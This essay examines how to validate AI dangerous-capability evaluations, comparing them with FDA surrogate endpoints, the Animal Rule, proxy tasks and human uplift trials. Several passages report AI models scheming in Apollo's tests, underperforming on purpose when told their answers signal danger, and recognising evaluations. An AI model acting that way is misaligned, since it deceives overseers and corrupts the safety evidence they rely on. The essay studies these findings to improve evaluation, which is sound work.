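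Most of the trials that Vilaca and colleagues analysed tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, while newer drugs build it. They had only two trials of other kinds of drug with bone density measured at two years, and both fit the relationship between density and fractures found for the older drugs. Using density at one year, they could include five. One of the drugs in these trials, romosozumab, raised density by about 6 per cent, compared with 1 to 3.5 per cent for three other bone-building drugs, and its effect on fractures was still within the predicted range. The three others appeared to prevent more spinal fractures than their effect on density predicted, although their trials were small and imprecise. Five trials were too few for a separate analysis, so the evidence that the relationship holds for new drugs is encouraging but not firm.

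AI evaluators need such extensions constantly. A new model may act as an agent where its predecessors only answered questions, or it may operate specialized biological design software. It is also likely to score outside the range of earlier models, and Molenberghs and colleagues advise that a useful threshold should lie well within the range of effects observed in past trials. The bone researchers could check their extrapolation by counting fractures, but a developer that applies an old threshold for catastrophic misuse to a new kind of model relies on an argument that the difference does not matter. The FDA's Animal Rule covers cases in which human trials would be unethical, but it replaces the missing human outcomes with outcomes in animals.

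### Accelerated approval and the missing confirmatory trial

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can license a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that has not been validated but is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial doesn't happen or finds no benefit. This looks like a natural model for AI, where developers and governments also have to act on tests that nobody has validated.

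Accelerated approval has a mixed record. It worked as intended for Avastin, a cancer drug that the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. According to an article that the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes, several randomised trials then found that the drug did not improve survival and had significant side effects, and the FDA revoked the approval for that use.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes less successful cases. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease because it slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency's scientific staff and outside advisers had opposed the decision. The FDA approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and when the Federation wrote, no completed study had confirmed that any of them helped patients. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab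 because it reduced a protein called beta-amyloid in the brain, although the agency's statisticians had found no association between that reduction and patients' symptoms in the main trials.

These were controversial decisions and may not be typical. But a wider comparison in *Confirming Hope* also suggests that plausible surrogates often don't closely track the outcome. Only one of 15 FDA studies of surrogates for cancer drugs found a strong correlation with survival. The Federation adds that manufacturers have little incentive to run a study that could discredit the surrogate their own product relies on.

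Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, recommend greater use of conditional approval, provided that later trials measure outcomes that matter to patients. Schultzberg similarly proposes that a company that releases high-scoring changes to AI products without A/B tests should still test a random sample of them, because otherwise it can't see the outcomes of the decisions it most needs to check. In a simulation where high scores stopped leading to better outcomes partway through, the share of harmful releases rose to 31 per cent, against a promised limit of 10 per cent. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of runs, while random audits of 40 per cent of the releases detected it in 96 per cent.

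The first reason the confirmatory step fails for catastrophes is that they are too rare to provide enough data. Suppose that attacks of some kind normally occur once in 50 years and a new model doubles the rate. Even if analysts knew the old rate exactly and could trace every attack, they would need about 450 years of observation for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The arrhythmia researchers could detect a larger relative increase in ten months because deaths were common among their patients.

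Those researchers could also limit the damage by stopping the trial, which they did after 78 deaths across the two groups. A confirmatory study of catastrophic misuse would offer no similar chance to stop early, because the first event it counted might kill thousands of people. Withdrawal is also less dependable for AI models than for drugs. The FDA can take a drug off the market, and a developer can close access to a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

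Other parts of accelerated approval could transfer. A developer could make a rule-out provisional, name the link in the chain that it had assumed, and commit to studying that link by a fixed date. This might be an uplift trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work, though such a trial could confirm only the link between score and human performance. If the study did not confirm the link or never took place, the stricter safeguards would apply automatically, which would remove the incentive to leave the study undone.

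## Checking predictions against related outcomes that can be observed

When evaluators cannot observe the harm a test predicts, they can check the prediction against a related outcome. For example, researchers can compare virology scores with how well people do harmless laboratory work, since they cannot compare them with biological attacks. The hard part is arguing that the result carries over to the dangerous case. American drug regulators have written rules for a similar argument.

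### The Animal Rule

In 1996, the US Army asked the FDA to approve pyridostigmine, an old drug for a muscle disease, as protection against the nerve agent soman. Nobody could ethically expose volunteers to soman, so the Army relied on animal experiments and on evidence that the drug affected the same blood enzyme in people. Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, describes the dispute inside the agency. Paul Leber, who directed one of its drug divisions, held that no "reasonable person" could rely on a surrogate until researchers had shown that it predicted outcomes in humans. Robert Temple, another senior official, thought animal data could in principle be enough but agreed that the Army's were not.

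In 2002, the FDA created a separate route for such products, now known as the Animal Rule. It applies to treatments for lethal or permanently disabling agents when human trials would be unethical and field trials are not feasible. The FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) sets four conditions:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent does its harm and how the product prevents it.
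2. The product works in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans would, or in a single species that researchers already know to be a good model.
3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, usually survival.
4. Data from animals and humans allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

These conditions concern only whether the product works. The company must still show in people that the product is safe, tell patients that the evidence of benefit comes from animals, and plan to study the product if doctors use it in an emergency.

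The FDA does not normally ask how a drug works if human trials show that it is effective. Quinine and the smallpox vaccine came into use before anyone accepted the germ theory of disease. Without human trials, however, understanding how a drug works is one of the few reasons to expect an animal result to hold in people.

One objection to requiring a second species was that repeated studies in one species should be enough. The FDA replied that repeating a study can show that a finding is credible, but the question here was whether the finding applied to humans. It added that there were "countless examples" of treatments that had worked in animals and then failed in people. Similarly, when AI evaluators add more questions of the same kind to a benchmark, they can make its result more credible without showing that it applies outside the benchmark.

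### How raxibacumab met the conditions

Aebersold counted only two approvals under the rule in its first nine years, including pyridostigmine, and both were new uses for drugs already on the market. In December 2012, raxibacumab, an antibody against anthrax, became the first biological product approved under the rule. Tsai and Morris (2015) set out the evidence for each of the rule's conditions in *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*.

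Anthrax bacteria kill largely by releasing a toxin. Antibiotics attack the bacteria but leave the toxin already in the body, whereas the drug raxibacumab binds to part of the toxin and stops it from attaching to cells. Researchers had studied this mechanism at length. They tested the drug in rabbits and monkeys, in which the disease resembles the human form. None of the untreated animals survived, compared with 44.4 per cent of treated rabbits and 64.3 per cent of treated monkeys. To set the human dose, the company developing the drug compared drug levels in the blood of animals and healthy volunteers. More than 300 volunteers also took part in safety studies.

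These results did not settle whether the drug would help a patient who was already taking antibiotics, as any real patient would be. *A Review of the Efficacy of FDA-Approved B. anthracis Anti-Toxin Agents* summarizes the first two experiments on that question, in which adding raxibacumab made no significant difference. Antibiotics given early saved nearly every animal, so the experiments, like a saturated benchmark, had no room to show an improvement.

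Researchers therefore made the experiment harder by delaying the antibiotics, so that survival among rabbits would be close to that seen in human patients. The human figure came from 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Eleven people developed the inhaled form of the disease and five died despite intensive treatment, a survival rate of 55 per cent. With antibiotics alone, 24 of 37 rabbits survived (65 per cent). With raxibacumab as well, 32 of 39 did (82 per cent). The difference of 17 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 37. Tsai and Morris give a p-value of 0.07 and the *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Expert Panel Meetings* gives 0.0874, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The FDA's advisers nevertheless voted overwhelmingly that the combination would benefit patients.

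The delayed-treatment experiment and an investigation of brain lesions in some treated animals together added two years and more than $10 million to the project. The final check, a field study, is still only planned. GlaxoSmithKline, which had acquired the drug, submitted a protocol for the study, which would start when doctors used the drug against anthrax.

### What an AI evaluation could and could not meet

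| Condition | Raxibacumab | What AI evaluators could show | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | The antibody blocks the toxin | Which steps of an attack the model helps with | How that help changes the chance of completing the attack |
| More than one species | Rabbits and monkeys | Similar results on several harmless tasks | Evidence that AI helps with attacks as it helps with those tasks |
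| Relevant endpoint | Survival | A working attack on isolated software, or finished harmless laboratory work | An endpoint close to a biological attack |
| Dose conversion | Drug levels in animal and human blood | Hours of use, or number of attempts | A common measure of exposure for trial participants and attackers |

Cyber evaluations come closest to the harm they predict, since they can use real software. In biology, the main obstacle is the outcome being measured, because a novice who completes a harmless laboratory task has still done only part of what an attacker would need to do.

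The eleven anthrax patients were too few for a trial, but researchers could use their cases to judge how sick the rabbits should be. AI evaluators have no comparable cases of catastrophic misuse to help them judge whether a harmless task is too easy or too hard.

The precedent also supports calling for safeguards better than it supports ruling out a danger. The FDA concludes from a drug's success in animals that it will probably work in people. An evaluator who sees a model greatly help people with a harmless task can similarly conclude that it would probably help with a related dangerous one, and call for safeguards. To rule out the danger, the evaluator would have to reason from the model's failure at the harmless task. But a drug that fails in rabbits might still work in people, and the Animal Rule gives no method for showing that it would not. The consequences of a mistake differ too,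 since a mistaken approval leaves patients with a useless drug that has already been tested for safety, while a mistaken rule-out could remove the only barrier to an attack.

### Proxy tasks and a measure of similarity

A proxy task is a harmless task chosen because it needs the same abilities as a dangerous one. Developers already use such tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a description of one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, designing the experiments and recovering from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

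*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to decide which proxies to trust. Experts rate each task on 18 features: four describe the thinking involved, six the fields of knowledge, four the resources, and four the risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity and how far its effects could spread. A formula combines the ratings of two tasks into a similarity index, *S*. A second formula converts the index into the probability that uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other well enough to be useful:

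*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*₀ − *β*₁*S*)).

The paper's example compares designing a way to make a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. It gives the two tasks a similarity of 0.78 and, with *β*₀ = 0.75 and *β*₁ = 1.59, a probability of 0.88 of counting as a valid pair. All these values are illustrative. With the same coefficients, two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a probability of 0.68. The similarity index also needs correcting, because doubling every feature's weight halves the similarity of every pair.

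In the example, the two tasks' ratings on the 14 features that describe the work have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets of ratings have the same proportions. On the four features that describe risk, the similarity is 0.65. The tasks are almost identical except in what makes one of them dangerous. Any safe proxy will tend to differ from the dangerous task in this way, so the scheme requires researchers to extrapolate along the features they cannot vary freely.

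The required level of prediction is also low. The main text requires an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, or a correlation above 0.5. A proxy must therefore explain more than a quarter of the variation in uplift on tasks that researchers did not use to fit the relationship. The appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25, or an *R*² of about 0.06. The table shows how many of the most dangerous tenth of models evaluators would catch by flagging the tenth with the highest uplift on a proxy. It assumes that uplift on the two tasks follows a joint normal distribution.

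| Correlation between proxy and target | Share of the most dangerous tenth flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 10% |
| 0.25 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 32% |

Even the stricter standard would miss about two thirds of the models that matter most. It might be good enough for choosing which proxies to study further, but not for clearing a model.

To validate a proxy directly, researchers would have to measure uplift on both the proxy task and the dangerous task it was meant to replace. The paper instead proposes showing first that a proxy predicts uplift on similar harmless tasks, and only then extending it to the dangerous one. That would be useful evidence, but the paper warns that findings from harmless tasks "do not readily generalize" to malicious ones, where people hide their methods and the concern is the most determined user, not the typical one.

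### Testing the forecaster

An evaluator can also check whether the people interpreting a test understand it well enough to predict the results of new tests. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In the main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator then builds a second set of tests, describes them to the developer and asks whether the model will pass each one. The developer must answer under supervision, without running the tests. The regulator then runs them and counts the correct predictions.

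A developer who cannot predict the second set has little basis for predicting what the model will do once millions of people use it. The regulator could then demand more tests or closer monitoring after release.

If a model fails 90 per cent of the new tests, a developer who always predicts failure will be right 90 per cent of the time without understanding anything. To detect this, Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The direction of an error also matters, because underestimating a dangerous ability could lead to a harmful release, but a regulator that penalizes only underestimates will encourage developers to exaggerate.

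Chan's proposal has no trial results to support it, and Chan concedes that running more tests might be a better use of the effort. Developers have started to do related work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulating how OpenAI's staff use its coding tool. Such forecasts are among the easiest predictions to check because a company can observe the outcomes within weeks.

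In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, the model itself makes the predictions. It reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. According to the description Turner quotes, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model cannot have seen the answers in training, and each answer comes from a real experiment instead of an examiner's opinion. The results are therefore close to a true criterion for the ability to pick promising hypotheses.

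The set is very small, though. If each prediction were scored as right or wrong, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of 21 right about 9 per cent of the time. Several results from one academic may also share a method or a theory, which would leave fewer than 21 independent cases. Choosing good experiments would also help a weapons programme, but it is a small part of building a weapon.

Physical experiments can check a model's designs as well as its forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that laboratory tests of proteins designed by the models found evidence of binding across five targets. This is much stronger evidence than a quiz score that a model can do real biology, but it doesn't show whether a novice could use the ability.

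### When precursor tests gave poor warning

In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built precursor tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. The tests measured two abilities that scheming seemed to require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In one of them, a model has to notice that a filter is altering its own output. Seven months later, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, which gave it an unusual chance to compare the precursor tests with what they were meant to predict. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the results of both sets on 22 models, run 100 times per test.

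Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how many hints the model received. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting scheming scores, but the hard ones were "neutral or actively misleading". Apollo also looked for pairs of thresholds that could serve as an alarm, so that any model scoring high on scheming would already have crossed a lower threshold on the precursors. The pairs that worked were often almost trivial, such as 0.32 on the precursors and 0.85 on scheming. With many stricter pairs, some models crossed the scheming threshold without crossing the precursor threshold. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

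The hard precursor tests probably failed because each depended on a single unusual insight. Few models check whether something is changing their words, so even very capable ones scored zero. A better test design might avoid this problem.

Another possible cause is that the precursor tests mostly measured how capable a model was, while the scheming tests also depended on what it was inclined to do. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a general intelligence index, so general ability could account for about two thirds of their variance. For scheming scores, the correlation was 0.412, which was not statistically significant and would correspond to about 17 per cent of the variance.

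This study was small and informal, and its target was another artificial test. But the conditions favoured success, because one organization built both sets within the same year and for the same purpose. It still could not predict one from the other with any confidence. Predicting real catastrophes from test scores is harder, because the two have less in common. Apollo recommends testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible.

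### Scores compared with ordinary work

Many more outcomes can be observed in ordinary work than in scheming or biology. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) compared six models on tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On the research tasks, Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard expected of an employee and Fable scored 17 points higher. A forecast based on the index alone would have missed this difference.

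This case involves only two models and one employer's tasks, so it cannot show how often this happens. It does illustrate Schultzberg's warning about pooling very different models. An index that separates one year's models from another's may still fail to rank two current models.

Writing code is only part of producing software that people use, so gains in coding may not lead to equal gains in releases or use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports.

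A simple bottleneck model shows how this can happen. If AI makes one stage 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by 30 per cent when that stage originally took up a share *c* of the time, where

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/2.8) = 1.3, so *c* ≈ 0.36.

Even if AI made that stage instantaneous, output would rise by only 56 per cent. A biological attack may have similar bottlenecks in materials and laboratory work, in which case even very large gains in planning would have a limited effect. But bottlenecks can change as AI takes on more of the work. An agent that also tests and releases the software would change the result, and measurements made before such agents existed would not have predicted by how much.

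### Persuasion, where the related outcome is close to the harm

Researchers can ethically study persuasion in a form close to the harmful one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that the effect went beyond questionnaire answers. This is among the best evidence that an ability measured in a controlled setting can affect behaviour that matters.

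Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a second experiment, with 3,160 people, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For some participants, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinion had moved by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

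An evaluator who tested only open persuasion and applied the result to a covert campaign would have overestimated the effect about twentyfold. Secrecy may explain the difference, but people may also have heard little of the covert chatbot's case, since it could argue only when the policy came up. Dose is again a problem here, as it is whenever a test exposes people to a model more intensively than real use would.

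The experiments also measured small changes in individuals. A campaign that reached a hundred million people might matter even if its effect were only one percentage point, so the smaller figure does not by itself rule out harm.

### Does the relation hold for harmful tasks?

All of these checks depend on an assumption about how uplift on a harmless task relates to uplift on the dangerous one. Let *g*(*s*) be the average uplift on the harmless task from models with a test score of *s*, and *h*(*s*) the average uplift on the dangerous task. To use *g*(*s*) as an estimate of *h*(*s*), evaluators have to assume that the two are equal. A rule-out requires only the weaker assumption that *h*(*s*) is no higher than *g*(*s*), but evaluators still need a reason to believe it.

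The best reason to treat related outcomes as evidence about dangerous ones is that the work is often the same. DNA fragments join by the same chemistry whether or not the finished sequence is dangerous, and a browser flaw works the same way whether a tester or a thief exploits it. A model that can troubleshoot one experiment can probably troubleshoot a similar one. The strong correlations between benchmarks on different subjects also suggest that much of a model's skill is general. An attacker may be able to split a dangerous task into harmless steps and ask for help with each one separately.

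Models may behave differently when a task looks dangerous. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in its pathology and molecular biology tests, yet on the questions they did answer, both outscored the newer model SecureBio was evaluating. The effect can also be subtler than refusal, as when one model underperformed after being told that its answers would count as evidence of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A harmless proxy may avoid both refusals and underperformance, and so reveal more of what the model can do. That helps when evaluators want to rule out a capability that could be misused, because attackers may find a way past refusals.

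The proxy and the real task may also require different knowledge. Published protocols and textbooks cover harmless work in detail, and some developers remove hazardous material from training data, so a model could be much better at the proxy than at the real task. OpenAI has begun to test both harmless and dangerous creativity in biology. Its EUREKA-Bench benchmark scores models on devising new methods in computational biology, partly as a proxy for the creativity that a novel weapon would require. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. In the report that Turner quotes, they concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. If OpenAI repeated both tests on several models, it could see whether a model's benchmark score predicts its ability to devise new threats.

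People's circumstances are harder to reproduce than a model's, and this could make a trial underestimate or overestimate the danger. A student with a failed experiment can ask a supervisor, so an AI model may add little, but someone working in secret has nobody to ask, and the same model could help them much more. In that case, a trial with ordinary students would underestimate the danger. But secrecy also makes it harder to buy materials or practise, and a model may be unable to help with either.

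Employers and hackers also need different levels of reliability. Epoch AI marked down models that did not reliably meet a professional standard, because an employer needs most of the work to be good. A hacker can easily retry after a failure, so a model too unreliable for any employer could still be very useful to a hacker.

The assumption is therefore strongest for narrow technical steps, especially in software, and much weaker for a complete biological attack or for a model acting on its own. Evaluators can gather evidence on it by measuring how much uplift varies from one harmless task to another. Suppose that models with a given score make people 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 times as successful on four harmless proxy tasks. If the logarithms of these ratios follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a fifth task of the same kind runs from 0.4 to 7.4. *Evaluating Human-AI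 Safety* gives a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and these four proxies could not rule that out. Twenty proxies with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 0.8 and 4.2.

That calculation applies to the dangerous task only if that task resembles the proxies about as much as they resemble one another. To make this plausible, researchers would have to choose proxies that share the difficulties of an attack, such as having no expert to ask, having no published method to follow and needing to keep the work hidden.

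## Uplift trials: measuring what a model adds to a person

Measuring uplift requires experiments on people. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined, and a simple comparison of users with non-users would attribute the effects of those advantages to the model.

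Few developers run uplift trials. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published one in which people planned or researched a biological attack, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, and put "None" for OpenAI despite its earlier study.

### How a trial works

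The participants stand in for a particular kind of attacker. Researchers recruit novices to learn about people with basic technical backgrounds, whom Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers. For more capable attackers, Anthropic has used PhD-level biologists with no weapons expertise, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards. A result for one group may not hold for the other, because a model can teach novices much that biologists already know, and biologists can ask it for help that novices would not think to request.

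The control group can usually use the internet, which Anthropic chose as "the most easily accessible alternative" to an AI model. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to take some care to keep AI out of this group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) told their control group to use a search tab that omits the summaries.

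Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial without safeguards estimates what the model could add for someone who gets past its refusals or steals it, while a trial with them estimates what the public product adds. Anthropic removed them for its planning trials, whereas Zhang and colleagues used models as released to the public.

If the task is to write a plan, experts mark it against a rubric, a list of points that a good plan should contain. Some rubrics also count critical failures, meaning single mistakes that would probably ruin a plan even if it scored 90 per cent.

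In the chain from test score to harm, an uplift trial covers the link from the model's ability to a person's performance, and only for the task that the researchers set. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, so that researchers can compare the model's ability with the person's performance. Uplift trials don't cover the later links. Participants attempt the task because the researchers pay them to, so the results don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, or whether a better model would increase that number. Participants in planning trials also don't carry out the plans they write, whereas those in laboratory trials, such as the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, do the physical work. In the formula *H* = *N* × *p* × *s*, a planning trial informs one component of *p*, the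 chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Ratios and differences

The same result can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. The table gives two invented tasks.

| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 1% | 40% |
| Success with the model | 4% | 60% |
| Risk ratio | 4 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 4.1 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3 points | 20 points |
| Extra successes per 1,000 people | 30 | 200 |

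The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other. The odds ratio does the same with the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The model quadruples the success rate on the hard task, but 97 people in 100 do no better with it.

The risk ratio is useful to risk analysts because, if an attack has several independent stages and a model helps with only one, the ratio for that stage is also the ratio for the whole attack. Suppose a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 10 to 20 per cent, and everything after planning succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a successful attack doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, but this is a gain of only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 10 for the planning stage. To turn a ratio into an amount of harm, an analyst also needs to know how often attacks would succeed without the model, which a trial on a stand-in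 task cannot measure.

A ratio of rubric scores is harder to interpret, because a score is not a probability and the ratio depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. If two plans score 25 and 63 out of 100, the ratio is 2.5. Without the 15 points that both earned for obvious steps, they would score 10 and 48, a ratio of 4.8, although the difference would still be 38 points.

Ratios also become infinite when somebody in the AI group succeeds and nobody in the control group does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which recommends the ratio as the main measure, treats an infinite result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the task is impossible without AI, but in a small trial the control group can score zero by chance. Suppose each group has ten people and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of success, with or without the model.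 In 23 per cent of such trials, somebody in the AI group would succeed and nobody in the control group would, which would raise the flag for a model that made no difference.

Researchers define uplift in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, notes that RAND counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, the UK AI Security Institute looks at harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for changes from one model version to the next. Readers comparing two published uplift figures should first check whether they measure the same thing.

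### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has published an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 among novices who planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and a ratio of 1.82 among PhD-level experts who planned how to reconstruct a virus.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes the novice trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte marked. Participants averaged 25 per cent with only the internet, 42 per cent with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70 times the internet-only score), and 63 per cent with Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

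Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would add significant risk. But the control group averaged 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' average scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75. In that case, no model could have reached either threshold for significant risk.

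The lower limit of 2.8 was also hard to apply with so few participants. Anthropic reports average scores for the control and Opus 4 groups, each plus or minus 13 points. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine members, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write higher-scoring plans, but it could not show that the ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic similarly judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

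The expert trials allow a comparison across model generations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the scores and ratios below, and dividing each score by its ratio gives the control group's score.

| Model | Score with the model | Ratio | Implied control score | Difference | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32 | 30.5% | 10 points | 9.57 |
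| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 27.4% | 22 points | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 33.9% | 33 points | 5.8 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the difference rose by almost half but the ratio rose by only 8 per cent, so the ratio alone might suggest that progress had nearly stopped. The two measures diverge because the control group also did better in the later trial. Anthropic gave both groups four days instead of two, which probably explains the control group's improvement. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier control score would give a ratio of 2.4, but that would attribute the effect of the two extra days to the model.

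The choice mattered because Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing ability. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, just below the first threshold. That gap of 0.03 means little, because it is far smaller than the uncertainty in any trial of ordinary size. Anthropic called both thresholds highly conservative, since one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and warned that the quality of a written protocol "may correlate poorly to real-world execution".

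Anthropic repeated the expert trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *RSP Evaluations*, part of the same set of notes as *CB Threat Models*. If the rubric still had 18 possible failures, that is below the limit of 4.5 that Anthropic set for Opus 4.5. Even so, nobody produced a complete protocol. The notes also give averages of 5.6 failures for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model is unlikely to have been less helpful, so the difference probably reflects variation between groups of participants. In another trial, experts planned a whole catastrophic scenario, and the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable.

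### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, two universities and the data company Scale AI, ran the broadest of these trials. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those in the AI group could consult several models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

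The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so "times more accurate" slightly overstates the effect. Accuracy was about 5 per cent among controls and a little over 17 per cent among novices with AI, or about three and a half times as high.

The gains varied widely between tasks. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without. On one ABC-Bench task, designing DNA fragments, they scored 77.8 per cent with AI and 16.7 per cent without. On another, evading the screening of DNA orders, both groups scored zero.

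On a long virology task, the control group scored slightly higher than the AI group (58.2 and 53.4 per cent), but the difference was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the right source. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from faster searching, which would help an attacker less if they already knew what to read.

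Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the virology test, the experts averaged 22.2 per cent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect of time.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3 per cent. Some participants presumably overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. An uplift trial therefore measures people's current skill at using a model as well as the model's ability. The result could rise without any change to the model as people learn to trust it more or hand it the whole task. So a test of the model alone can be the more cautious guide to what a novice might achieve on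 a computer-based task.

Only ten participants, with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, supplied the results for six of the eight task sets. Each alternated between working with and without AI, which removes the effect of differences in ability between participants. But anything they learned from a model could have helped them later when they worked without one, which would make the uplift look smaller. The other 47 participants, who could program, did the two sets of coding tasks, and each worked only with AI or only without it.

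### What the control group has

A trial whose controls use the internet estimates how much a model helps people beyond what the internet provides. Developers sometimes want to know how much a new model adds to the danger from existing models instead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a model that anyone can download, with Kimi K3, an open model that was already available, to assess whether releasing Beam would add to that danger.

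Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, ten used Kimi K3, and none could use anything else. The researchers hid the models' names, an advantage over ordinary uplift trials, where people always know whether they have AI. One expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but only two of the ten Kimi users and one of the ten Beam users scored above zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI describes the gap as a slight safety advantage for Beam but adds that the result is not statistically significant.

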